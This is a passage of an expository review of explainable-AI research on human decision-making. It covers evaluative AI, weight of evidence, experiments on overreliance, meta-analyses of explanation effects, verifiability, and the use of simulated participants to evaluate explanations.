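Evaluative AI uses a general model of people, in which they generate hypotheses and compare them with the evidence. The software does not need to estimate which hypothesis a particular doctor has in mind, because she selects it with a click. By contrast, model reconciliation required a guess about what was on the supervisor's map, and Buçinca and colleagues had to predict a foil from other people's choices.

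If h is the hypothesis she selects, the explanation has the form e = g(x, f, h). The human model H influenced only the design of the screen and is not part of the running software. An auditor who knows what she selected can therefore reproduce what she saw, and the software holds no profile of her that anyone could exploit. But the software also has no information about which evidence she already knows or which diagnosis she has forgotten.

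Miller wants software to make use of an expert's first impressions, whereas Wang and colleagues treat intuition mainly as a source of error. Miller cites a gastroenterology study in which intuitive diagnosis was more successful than deliberately testing hypotheses. He intends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore the options.

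His example is a screen for diagnosing skin lesions. It lists seven possible diagnoses, with the three likely ones in bold. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, she sees that the lesion's position on the back, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support the diagnosis, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it.

### How to weigh a finding

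Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, put numbers on such evidence using a measure called weight of evidence. For a finding x and a hypothesis h,

woe(h | x) = ln [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

The weight is positive if the finding is more common when h is true than when h is false, negative if the finding is less common, and zero if it is equally common. By Bayes' rule, the finding adds this weight to the log odds of h.

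Suppose a patient has either cancer or an infection, and the doctor favours cancer. There are two findings, and the figures are invented.

| Finding | Frequency with cancer | Frequency with infection | Weight for cancer | Weight for infection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious area on the scan | 80% | 20% | +1.39 | −1.39 |
| PSA lower on a repeat test | 20% | 50% | −0.92 | +0.92 |
| Total | | | +0.47 | −0.47 |

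The scan supports the doctor's diagnosis of cancer, and the repeat test counts against it. If cancer and infection were equally likely to begin with, the scan alone would raise the probability of cancer to 80 percent, and the repeat test would then lower it to 62 percent. If infection were four times as common as cancer, the same two findings would put the probability of cancer at 29 percent. Evidence that favours a diagnosis on balance therefore does not necessarily make it probable, and the doctor still needs the base rate.

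Adding the weights assumes that the findings are independent among patients with the same diagnosis. If the radiologist marked the area partly because the PSA was high, the total counts some of the information twice. Le and colleagues used a naive Bayes classifier, a simple AI model that makes the same assumption. The evidence comes from the same probabilities as the prediction, so they did not need a separate method to approximate how the model works.

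The doctor can also discount a finding. Le and colleagues represent this by multiplying each weight by a number for its importance to her. She would in effect set the number to zero for hair that happens to cover part of a skin image. She does this in her head, so the software does not need the number.

### Showing the evidence for every answer

To test the approach, Le and colleagues asked 302 people recruited online to judge whether the price of each of 12 houses was low, medium or high. Participants saw six features of each house and divided 100 points of likelihood among the three prices. One group saw the AI's prediction with the evidence for and against it. Another saw the same evidence without the prediction, so they did not know which price the evidence was about. The hypothesis-driven group saw the evidence for all three prices and no prediction. The researchers chose the houses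 so that the AI was wrong about half of them.

| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence only, price hidden | Evidence for all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 102 | 99 | 101 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong (%) | 73.9 | 54.2 | 53.3 |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right (%) | 17.8 | 41.3 | 24.4 |
| Minutes taken | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

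People who saw evidence for all three prices scored significantly better than either of the other groups and took no longer. They overrelied on the AI about 21 percentage points less than people who saw the prediction, and underrelied on it about 7 points more. Both differences were statistically significant.

Le and colleagues describe the better score as greater decision accuracy, but the score, as they define it, compares a person's confidence in an answer with whether that answer was right. Someone who is 34 percent confident in a wrong price scores 0.12, which is better than the 0.16 of someone who is 60 percent confident in the right price. Some of the improvement could therefore come from people being less sure of their mistakes. That is useful, though a doctor must eventually decide whether to order a biopsy.

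The balance of errors also depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose the rates in the table stayed the same and everyone who rejected a wrong prediction then picked the right price. If the AI were right less than about 76 percent of the time, seeing all the evidence would produce more correct answers than seeing the prediction. With a more accurate AI, the extra underreliance would cause more errors than the reduced overreliance prevented.

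In a second experiment, 95 other people explained their answers in writing. On ten of the 12 houses, people who saw evidence for every price were the most likely to say that they had used it. Some noticed that two prices had similar support and became less certain, as Miller would hope. But for one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price, with strong evidence against a high one. Every participant in this group chose medium, but the actual price was high. They had no recommendation to follow, but they relied on evidence from the same mistaken AI model.

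### Letting people ask for the evidence

Miller acknowledges that people who ignore recommendations and explanations may also ignore evidence. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, tested this by putting the evidence behind two buttons, one for each side of the argument. The 375 participants, all in Germany, estimated the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income. They saw 20 facts about each person and could earn up to £6 for accurate estimates.

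The AI was right about 15 of the 20 people in the experiment. To present the evidence, Kornowicz divided the AI's SHAP scores into positive and negative ones and showed them as bar charts with a written description. The experiment used the standard Brier score, which compares the stated probability with the actual outcome. Answering 50 percent every time gives a score of 0.25.

| Help | Participants | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
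|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 0.200 | 41.3 |
| Recommendation | 77 | 0.173 | 41.2 |
| Evidence, always visible | 64 | 0.185 | 56.4 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57.2 |
| Evidence on request | 91 | 0.230 | 51.7 |

People who had to request the evidence had the worst average score, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.154). They were significantly slower than people who got no help or only a recommendation, but did not report more mental effort.

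Of these 91 people, 63 percent opened the evidence on both sides for every estimate, usually within a few seconds of each other. Kornowicz considers this superficial. Clicks are weak evidence of how carefully people thought, because someone who opens both sides at once may still compare them carefully. The written accounts give Kornowicz's view some further support. In them, 92 percent of people with no help mentioned at least one fact about the person they were judging, compared with 55 percent of those who could request evidence. Kornowicz suggests that people may have handed over part of their thinking to the AI. The other groups with AI help showed a similar pattern, so withholding the recommendation apparently did not prevent this.

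### Whether the two results conflict

Both studies compared giving people evidence alone with giving them a recommendation plus evidence. Le and colleagues found an advantage for evidence alone. Kornowicz's averages also leaned towards evidence alone when the evidence was always visible, but towards the recommendation plus evidence when people had to ask for the evidence. However, the two studies' scores measure different things. Kornowicz also planned the sample to detect medium-sized effects and collected only four estimates per person, so the study could have missed a small benefit.

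The evidence also differed. In Le and colleagues' study, each house had three possible prices, and the evidence could favour two of them at once. In Kornowicz's study, income had two possible answers, so every argument for one was an argument against the other. Kornowicz's participants were in effect reading an ordinary SHAP chart in two halves, with no further hypotheses to explore. They also had to consider 20 facts instead of six and ask for the evidence, which Le and colleagues' participants saw automatically.

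The accuracy of the AI may matter most. In the house-price study the AI was wrong half the time, so people could gain a lot by doubting it. Kornowicz's AI was right 75 percent of the time, which is almost exactly where the advantage in correct answers disappears in the calculation above. It was also only slightly better than unaided people (0.178 against 0.200, where lower is better), which left little room for any kind of help to improve their estimates.

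The results are therefore compatible. Showing evidence for every option can reduce overreliance on an AI that is often wrong, but neither study shows that it improves decisions when the AI is accurate. The house-price study had no unaided group, so it cannot show whether participants did better than they would have alone.

### What is known about experts

Both experiments used laypeople, although Miller's argument is about experts. *Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for experts, in which a doctor uploads a skin image, selects one of seven diagnoses and sees which visual features support or oppose it. One version uses features with medical names, such as "regular pigmentation", and another finds its own features and numbers them. With the best of three image classifiers, the version with named features had an F1 score, which combines missed and false diagnoses,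 of 79.5, compared with 80.3 for the original classifier. Providing the evidence therefore reduced accuracy only slightly, but the researchers left evaluation by experts to future work. Materials for a skin-cancer study, *Domain 2*, compare an interface that gives recommendations with a hypothesis-driven one and include a question about participants' experience of diagnosing the disease.

In a more recent dermatology study, described in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, people deferred more to the AI if they saw its explanation before making their own diagnosis. This supports Miller's order of events. The article suggests having users commit to a hypothesis first and then using the AI to point out other possibilities. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) is less encouraging. It reports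 that clinicians did best when they saw only the prediction, which suggests that they may not benefit from more material to examine. However, the explanations in that study were for the AI's answer, not the clinicians' own.

Experts may also want evidence from other cases. In the sepsis study by Sivaraman and colleagues, clinicians were much more interested in AI information about discretionary decisions if it gave them accurate evidence from past patients that went beyond the medical literature. A list of findings from the current patient's record would not provide this. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a long-term clinical case study that uses Miller's proposal as its perspective, repeats his warning that decision-makers may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation.

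### When nobody raises the right hypothesis

Both experiments showed the possible answers on the screen. A doctor has to think of them herself, so evidence on request may not help if she never asks about the right one.

Suppose she is considering only cancer and infection, but the patient has a benign enlargement of the prostate, which can also raise PSA. His scan shows a large gland. In this made-up example, a large gland is found in 30 percent of men with cancer, 10 percent with an infection and 90 percent with benign enlargement, and the three conditions were equally likely before the scan.

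If the software's list includes all three diagnoses, the large gland has a weight of −0.51 for cancer and −1.79 for infection. She sees that the finding counts against both of her hypotheses, which is a clue that she has missed something, but the screen doesn't show what. If the software's list also omits benign enlargement, "not cancer" can only mean infection, and the weight for cancer becomes +1.10, so the same finding now supports the wrong diagnosis.

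When the right diagnosis is on the software's list, the software can bring it to her attention in several ways. Miller suggests showing every option whose probability is close to that of the most likely one, perhaps without the probabilities. Kornowicz reports some evidence for this from Cresswell and colleagues, who found in 2024 that people classified images more accurately when they saw a set of likely answers. But when only one option is likely, the set contains only that option, so showing it amounts to recommending it.

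The software could instead wait for her answer and intervene only if it strongly disagrees, which is close to what the dermatology researchers suggest. This keeps the AI from influencing her first thoughts, but she will soon learn that it agrees whenever it doesn't intervene. Miller also proposes letting her start from the findings. She would select the large gland as important, and the software would show that it points to benign enlargement. The software would give no overall verdict, but this approach depends on her picking the right finding.

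In other proposals, the person and the AI search for hypotheses together. In *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), the AI retrieves new hypotheses as the person adds her own reasoning, and the exchange continues until the support for at least one hypothesis passes a threshold. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (2026) describes a system that offers a ranked list of hypotheses, with a network of arguments for and against each. The user can dispute the weight of an argument or add evidence and hypotheses that the system lacks. The doctor could add the urinary infection that isn't in the patient's record. However, she may fixate on the first hypothesis in the list as she would on a recommendation.

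None of this finds a diagnosis that the doctor hasn't considered and the software doesn't include. Weights of evidence only compare the listed hypotheses with one another, so they cannot show that one is missing, but the probabilities used to calculate them sometimes can. For example, a large gland is fairly uncommon with cancer and rare with an infection. If the software reported this as well as the +1.10, the doctor would have a reason to look for other diagnoses.

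## Do explanations built without a human model improve decisions?

Researchers who build human models often start from the complaint that ordinary explanations do not improve decisions. Defenders of model-side explanation can answer that people usually decide better with an explained AI than alone. Both claims can be true of the same experiment, because the second comparison includes the benefit of the AI's advice as well as any benefit of the explanations.

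### Three comparisons that people confuse

The results of Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment look very different depending on the comparison. In the table, "explanation" means the real heatmap shown with the AI's label, and the better of person and AI is the AI.

| Comparison | What it measures | Difference in Lai and Tan's experiment (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone and person with explained AI | The effect of the prediction and the explanation together | +21.4 |
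| Person with unexplained AI and person with explained AI | The effect of adding the explanation | +10.6 |
| Person with explained AI and the better of person and AI | Complementary performance | −14.5 |

Only a comparison between people who see AI predictions with explanations and people who see the same predictions without them can isolate the effect of the explanations. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found, in an experiment on two real datasets, that AI predictions generally made people more accurate but that explanations had no clear further benefit. The researchers point out that without a group that saw only the predictions, they could have reasonably but wrongly concluded that explainable AI improves decisions. Even when a study includes such a group and finds a benefit, the explanations may have persuaded people rather than informed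 them, as Lai and Tan's random heatmaps suggest.

An AI can be useful without achieving complementary performance. If law or safety requires a doctor to make the decision, the hospital cannot use the AI alone, so whether she decides better with the AI than without it matters more than whether the two together outperform the AI alone.

### What the pooled experiments found

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. The experiments measure performance in different units, so researchers divide the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, which describes how much individual scores vary. This effect size is called Hedges' g. If the standard deviation of people's accuracy is 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 means that one group's average is 5 points higher. Researchers also report I², the percentage of the variation between results that sampling error does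 not explain. When I² is high, the average effect may be a poor guide to any particular experiment.

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) analysed 44 studies from nine papers, by the count in *Explain To Decide* (2023). They found that AI with explanations improved people's performance, but that the explanations had no effect compared with AI predictions alone. Later analyses cover many more experiments.

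Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies from 27 papers, all of which measured whether people chose the right answer in a classification task. Haag left out studies of forward simulation and studies that gave explanations only after the task. The comparison of people using explained AI with people working alone includes 4,589 participants, and the comparison with people using AI without explanations includes 7,706.

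Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, included only experiments that reported results for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. They found 74 papers describing 106 independent experiments, each with its own participants. These experiments provide 370 effect sizes, because an experiment with several treatment groups or measures can provide more than one.

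The same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) have since automated the process in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find papers, decide which qualify, extract the numbers and update the results as new papers appear. The October 2026 run has 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, all on generative AI, but only 171 of them include a result for the AI alone. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check.

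| Comparison | Analysis | g | 95% interval | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained AI against person alone | Haag, 2026 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 86% |
| Any AI help against person alone | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 | 93.8% |
| Generative AI help against person alone | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 | 92.9% |
| Explained AI against unexplained AI | Haag, 2026 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 50% |
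| Person and AI against the better of the two | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 | 97.7% |
| Person and generative AI against the better of the two | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 | 93.8% |

On average, people do better with an AI than alone, but worse than the better of the two, person or AI, would do alone. Explanations add little. Haag's effect of 0.09 standard deviations is less than one percentage point of accuracy if the standard deviation is 10 points.

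### How firm is the small effect of explanations?

Two years earlier, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024) had also reported an estimate of 0.09, based on 14 papers, with an interval of −0.01 to 0.18. The later estimate drew on more studies and was more precise, but it was no larger.

The effect may be even smaller. Haag rated each study's risk of bias from flaws in design or reporting. The effect of explanations was 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the average falls to 0.07, with an interval of −0.01 to 0.15, so the average effect could be zero.

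Changing the explanation format doesn't seem to help much. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. But the intervals for examples and counterfactuals are wide, so either could still have a moderate benefit or harm.

The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues is consistent with Haag's on this point. People working with an AI outperformed people working alone by 0.62 when the AI gave explanations and by 0.65 when it did not. This evidence is weaker than Haag's because AIs with and without explanations were often tested in different experiments, with different tasks and participants.

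For generative AI, Vaccaro and colleagues found that working with the AI improved on the person's performance alone by more when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). They treat the finding as exploratory. They tested many features of the experiments one at a time, without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways. A language model's explanation can include facts and arguments about the case that would not appear on a chart of SHAP scores, so the result may not apply to feature attributions.

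### When the person and the AI beat both

Combinations of a person and an AI do worse on average than the better of the two alone, but the result depends on which one is better. In the 2024 analysis, when people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI alone was better, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy for different tasks.

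| Task | Person alone (%) | AI alone (%) | Together (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 |
| Identifying birds | 81 | 73 | 90 |

People who are good at a task may also be better at deciding when to trust the AI. This fits Chen and colleagues' argument that people need relevant intuitions to notice an AI's errors.

### What the averages leave out

The evidence on doctors is more limited. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 evaluations of medical decision support that included explanations. Most used explanations computed after training, such as SHAP scores or saliency maps, and the typical study had fewer than 25 clinicians. Explanations generally increased clinicians' trust and their confidence in their diagnoses. They also often increased mental effort and did not match how clinicians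 reason.

A doctor can become more confident in a wrong diagnosis, so these results do not establish that patients would benefit. The samples are also too small to detect a realistic effect on decisions. A study that splits 25 clinicians into two groups has at least an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if g is about 1.2 or more. Detecting Haag's g of 0.09 with the same reliability would take about 3,900 people.

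An average near zero can also come from effects that cancel out. Suppose people are right 65 percent of the time and an AI 85 percent, independently of each other, on a yes-or-no question. They disagree on 39.5 percent of cases, and the AI is right in about three-quarters of those. If an explanation persuades people to switch to the AI's answer in an extra tenth of disagreements, regardless of who is right, their accuracy rises by 2 points. If the two accuracy rates are swapped, the same explanation lowers people's accuracy by 2 points. Pooling the two experiments would give an average of zero, although the explanation changed decisions in both.

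*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* and the dermatology study that MIT described suggest that explanations can have this persuasive effect. Li, Lu and Yin's diabetes experiment and Buçinca and colleagues' study of when to explain suggest that people's habits of thinking may also matter, but neither shows who benefits from an ordinary explanation. Haag could not compare people by their knowledge of AI or their trust in it because most studies lacked suitable measures.

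### Explanations that let people check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability*, by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, gives an account of these weak results that does not depend on a human model. They argue that an explanation can produce complementary performance only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer.

In one of their examples, an AI predicts whether a maze has a way through. Without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze herself or take the answer on trust. If the AI highlights a path, she can trace it and quickly see whether it crosses a wall. She accepts the answer if the path is valid and searches for a route herself if it is not. The check can confirm that there is a way through but cannot rule one out, since another path may be valid.

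Explanations that let people tell when an AI is right can make even a poor AI helpful. Fok and Weld imagine Avery, who labels 80 percent of images correctly, working with an AI that is right only 10 percent of the time. If she can always tell when it is right, she accepts those answers and labels the other images herself. Her accuracy rises from 80 to 82 percent (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8).

An AI's judgement of whether a film review is positive is harder to verify. In their example, the AI wrongly classifies a review as positive and highlights praise for the special effects and the theme. The review does contain that praise, but the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. To find the mistake, the reader has to read the whole review, which she would have done without the AI. Highlighting works much better for a factual question, such as where Einstein was born, because one sentence from a trusted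 source can settle it.

For some decisions, no explanation could let a person fully check the AI's prediction. Whether a defendant will reoffend, for example, depends partly on events that have not happened yet. Similarly, a doctor cannot confirm a cancer diagnosis from a bar chart explaining the AI's prediction.

Fok and Weld support their theory with 29 results from earlier studies. They judge that the explanations let people verify the AI's recommendation in five of them, and in all five the person and AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw the AI's recommendation and confidence without an explanation.

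The pattern is striking, but it is not an independent test, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves to account for results already published. The five successes all involved mazes or question answering, so something else about those tasks could be responsible. For a stronger test, researchers could ask people who do not know the results to rate how far each explanation allows verification, then use those ratings to predict the outcomes of new experiments.

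### Better decisions without verification

Guo, Ustun and Hullman reply that an explanation can also help a person extract information from the case. In the biopsy example, highlighting the suspicious area on the scan improved the doctor's average score, though it did not let her verify that any one patient had cancer. Thirty percent of the extra biopsies she ordered would have found no disease.

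This is a good objection to the idea that explanations can improve decisions only through verification. The house-price experiment supports the objection, because highlights chosen with ILIV-SHAP reduced people's errors with one of the two AI models, although nobody could use the highlights to check a price. The objection is weaker against Fok and Weld's narrower claim about complementary performance, because the experiment compared displays with one another and did not show that people assisted by the AI did better than the AI alone.

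The disagreement also depends on what counts as verification. Fok and Weld treat verification as a matter of degree and accept that an explanation may help just by making the answer easier to check. They could therefore describe noticing the suspicious area as partial verification. But if every useful piece of evidence counts as verification, it is hard to imagine a result that would refute their theory.

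### Is the missing human model the cause?

Someone could conclude from Haag's 0.09 that explanations fail because they leave out the person. That conclusion needs a comparison Haag did not make. Write Q for the average quality of people's decisions with a given display. Haag estimated the benefit of adding an explanation to a prediction:

Q(y and e) − Q(y)

The claim about the missing human model concerns the benefit of using H to produce the explanation:

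Q(y and e with H) − Q(y and e without H)

A small benefit from adding an explanation does not show whether using H has a large benefit, a small one or none. The meta-analyses cannot resolve this because Haag grouped explanations by format, and Vaccaro and colleagues recorded only whether the AI gave an explanation. A chart designed for a particular reader would therefore have counted the same as a standard chart.

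There are other possible causes. People may already be using nearly all the information in the case, leaving little for any explanation to add. They may not read the explanation, or may have no way to check the answer. Haag favours the possibility that the presentation did not suit the task. For instance, a counterfactual may help someone explore alternatives but slow down a quick classification. A designer could fix this mismatch for every reader at once, without modelling any of them.

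The maze also shows that an explanation can succeed without a formal human model, because everyone sees the same path. Fok and Weld acknowledge that the person must know what makes a path valid, but nearly everyone does, so estimating each reader's knowledge of mazes would help very little. A human model is more useful when readers differ in ways that affect what they need to see, as when one doctor knows about the urinary infection and another does not.

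The same gap in the evidence weakens a recommendation by Vaccaro and colleagues. They found that explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together, and suggest that researchers may wish to give explanations less emphasis. That may be sensible for further studies of standard charts, but their result gives little information about explanations that use a human model.

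### An experiment that would isolate the human model

Some experiments in earlier sections come close to the comparison needed. Lai, Zhang and colleagues used a human model only to decide which highlighted words to grey out, but any benefit may have come from the panel's knowledge of the task rather than knowledge of the reader.

An experiment could separate the two by giving some people an explanation meant for someone else. Suppose each doctor assesses 40 past patients whose diagnoses the researchers know. Every doctor who gets an explanation sees the same AI score and the same ten findings for each patient, with attributions that have passed a faithfulness test. These doctors' groups differ only in which three findings appear in bold.

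| Group | Findings in bold |
|---|---|
| Score only | None, because this group does not see the findings |
| Random | Three chosen at random |
| Model-side | The three with the largest attributions |
| Own human model | The three that the doctor's human model predicts will help her most |
| Colleague's human model | The three chosen in the same way for another doctor |

All the doctors would first judge a separate set of patients without help, so that everyone gets the same practice and the researchers can use these decisions to fit the human models. The researchers would also give some doctors an extra fact about certain patients, such as a recent infection, to see whether the bold findings lead them to ignore it.

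The difference between the own-model and model-side groups would estimate how much the method loses by leaving the person out. If the own-model group also beat the colleague's-model group, that would be a reason to personalise explanations. If those two did equally well and both beat the model-side group, a human model of a typical doctor would probably be enough. The random group would show whether bold type has an effect regardless of which findings it marks.

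The AI should be wrong about as often as it would be in a hospital, and the researchers should report results separately for its correct and incorrect scores. Otherwise, an explanation that simply made doctors agree with an accurate AI would look like a success. The experiment would also need about 390 doctors per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of g = 0.2 between two groups. Showing each doctor several displays, with different patients for each, would reduce that number, but what doctors learned from one display could affect how they used the next.

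If the human model made no difference, the researchers would have to check how well it had predicted the doctors' decisions on new patients. If it predicted them badly, the experiment would have shown only that a poor human model does not help.

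## Can a simulated person stand in for a real one?

An experiment with hundreds of doctors in each group can compare only a handful of displays. Simulated doctors could try thousands at little cost. Some researchers already use simulated participants; Guo and colleagues, for example, used a language model in place of people in one of their demonstrations. But a simulation can guide the design of explanations only if real people would respond to those explanations much as the simulated people do.

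### Order, size and individual decisions

The least demanding claim is that a simulation ranks explanations in the same order as tests on people would. Suppose doctors decide correctly for 68 percent of patients with a standard chart, 70 percent with similar cases and 73 percent with a chart that highlights the scan. A simulation that predicts 80, 85 and 95 percent has the order right. To support this claim, researchers need to test the same explanations on people and on the simulation. They need enough explanations to make a lucky match unlikely, since a random order of three is right one time in six.

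A stronger claim is that the simulation reproduces the size of effects. Highlighting the scan improves the doctors' decisions by 5 points over the standard chart, but the simulation predicts 15. That error would badly mislead a hospital deciding whether the new chart is worth its cost. To test this claim, researchers also need to know how much the human result would change with a new group of doctors, since a second group would not match the first exactly either.

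The most demanding claim is that the simulation predicts what a particular doctor will decide about a particular patient. Testing this requires her decisions on cases that weren't used to build the simulation and, ideally, a measure of how consistently she repeats her own answers. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which language models simulated 1,000 people using long interviews with them. The simulations reproduced people's survey answers 85 percent as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later.

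A simulation can predict most individual decisions correctly and still get the size, or even the direction, of an effect wrong. Suppose doctors order biopsies for 50 percent of patients with chart A and 55 percent with chart B, and a simulation predicts 95 percent of their decisions correctly with each chart. If all its errors are extra biopsies with chart A and omitted ones with chart B, it will predict 55 percent for A and 50 percent for B, and researchers would wrongly conclude that chart B leads to fewer biopsies.

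### Training an agent on what people see

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced SimEvals, a method that simulates a participant without imitating human thought. Researchers first generate many example questions, each containing the information a participant would see and the correct answer. They then train a machine-learning model, called the agent, to predict the answer from that information, and test it on new questions. If the agent does better with one explanation than another, the first contains more usable information for the task.

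One of their tasks was about a familiar weakness of SHAP, whose scores don't reliably show how the output changes when an input rises. Participants saw a piece of furniture's height, length and price and had to say whether the price would go up if the item were longer. Three of the four groups also saw importance scores for height and length, which came from LIME, SHAP or a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each input. The AI model that set the prices could change from item to item, so memorising whether longer furniture usually costs more didn't help.

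The researchers recruited 80 people online, 20 for each group. Everyone answered 15 practice questions with feedback and then 15 test questions without it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the test.

| Explanation | Agent, 4 training examples | Agent, 1,000 training examples | People, 15 practice questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 92.9 | 99.7 | 69.4 |
| SHAP | 56.3 | 64.9 | 41.4 |
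| GAM | 56.0 | 63.5 | 45.7 |
| None | 52.1 | 60.3 | 48.6 |

The agent singled out LIME, and people also did significantly better with it than with anything else. LIME approximates the AI model near each case with a simple formula, so the sign of the score for length is a good guide to whether the price will rise or fall.

SimEvals also matched people's results on two other tasks. In forward simulation, both the agent and people did best with LIME. In detecting a fault in an AI model's training data, both did best with SHAP and GAM, and LIME was of little use. This is good evidence that the method can separate promising explanations from unhelpful ones. But the evidence covers only three tasks, with three or four displays each, and none of the tasks required people to decide whether to follow an AI's advice.

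The evidence does not show that a simulated agent can predict the size of an effect in people. In the furniture task, LIME's advantage over no explanation was 39 points for the agent and 21 for people. Chen, Johnson and colleagues warn against using the agent's accuracy to predict human accuracy, and they intend SimEvals for choosing what to test on people.

### Information that people do not use

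The agent could use LIME better after four examples than people could after 15. Many participants worked out how to use the importance scores, but others did not. In pilot studies, people had struggled when the furniture had three or more features, so the researchers used only two features. They had also tried defining the scores more fully, but several people thought the definition meant that a positive score for length made a longer item cost more. The agent could not misread instructions because it received only numbers.

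The agent is also hard to mislead, because it learns from the correct answers. If an explanation always pointed in the wrong direction, the agent would learn to reverse it and score 100 percent, while people who took it at face value would score zero. SHAP may have misled some participants. The 95 percent interval for the accuracy of participants shown SHAP runs from about 35 to 48 percent, slightly below chance, although they did not do significantly worse than people with no explanation. Chen, Johnson and colleagues recommend checking faithfulness separately, so that researchers do not select an explanation that helps the agent but misleads people.

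Like the ideal decision-maker in Guo and colleagues' framework, the agent measures what someone could learn from a display. This makes SimEvals better at rejecting explanations than at approving them. If the agent learns nothing from 1,000 examples, the display probably lacks the information people would need. Even then, a person may have knowledge that the agent lacks. The bar for PSA helped the doctor because she had heard about the infection, and an agent trained on the patient's record could not use the bar that way.

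### Language models in place of participants

A language model has some knowledge of the world and can read the same instructions as a participant, so it might respond more like people do. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to evaluate concept explanations, which describe an AI model's internal activity in terms of broader ideas instead of single inputs. The prompt lists which concepts matter for each answer and, in some versions, includes sample texts with the AI model's classifications. The language model then predicts how the AI model will classify new texts. The researchers ran 24,560 such tests with GPT-4o-mini for about $7.

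GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Gemini 1.5 produced similar rankings of the methods for finding concepts, with the same method first. There was no human benchmark, and Poché and colleagues acknowledge there is "no actual proof" that people would produce a similar ranking. Agreement among language models is weak evidence about people, because the models are trained on much the same text and may share faults. GPT-4o-mini also seemed not to use the explanations when it was given the real category names, presumably because it could classify the texts without them. The explanations clearly helped only after the researchers replaced names like "Surgeon" with labels like "Class_0".

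Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, compared language models with people. They adapted five published human studies for 14 language models, most released in 2025 or 2026, and checked only whether the models' results came in the same order as the people's. Their measure, Spearman's rank correlation, is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relationship and −1 for the reverse order.

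| Purpose of the explanation | Result with people | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching a rule | Counterfactuals best, then causes, then no explanation | 0.71 |
| Predicting income with an AI's advice | Advice with similar cases best, then no AI, then advice with feature scores | 0.67 |
| Recommending a film | Ratings of six displays | 0.76 |
| Improving an AI model's training data | Information about data and AI model best, then data only, then AI model only | 0.57 |
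| Telling loan applicants what to change | People less willing to make larger changes | 0.51 |

The overall average was 0.65, but three of the studies had only three conditions. With three conditions and no ties, the correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and a random order scores 0.5 or better half the time. In the income task, which is closest to the doctor's situation, four of the 14 language models put the conditions in the same order as people did, and nine scored 0.5, which means they swapped two neighbouring conditions. All 14 scores were positive. That would be very unlikely if the language models were guessing independently, but they are not independent of each other. The task also had no condition with advice but no explanation, so the ranking does not isolate the effect of the explanations.

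Language models did worse as stand-ins when they were too good at the task. In a version of the advice study with short biographies, the models were so accurate on their own that advice could add little, and Kenny and colleagues left that version out of the main results. More capable models were not always better stand-ins. GPT-5 mini had the highest overall correlation, 0.88, while Claude Opus 4.8 had 0.61 and tended to disagree with people about which information helps improve an AI model. The researchers had to reconstruct some of the original materials, so part of the disagreement may come from differences between the studies.

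### Small differences are the hardest to rank

Kenny and colleagues explain how a simulation can get the order right when its numbers are wrong. Two faulty thermometers can still show which of two rooms is warmer if their errors are similar. Write m for the average human result with an explanation and ε for the simulation's error. The simulation is sure to rank explanations i and j correctly if

|εᵢ − εⱼ| < |mᵢ − mⱼ|

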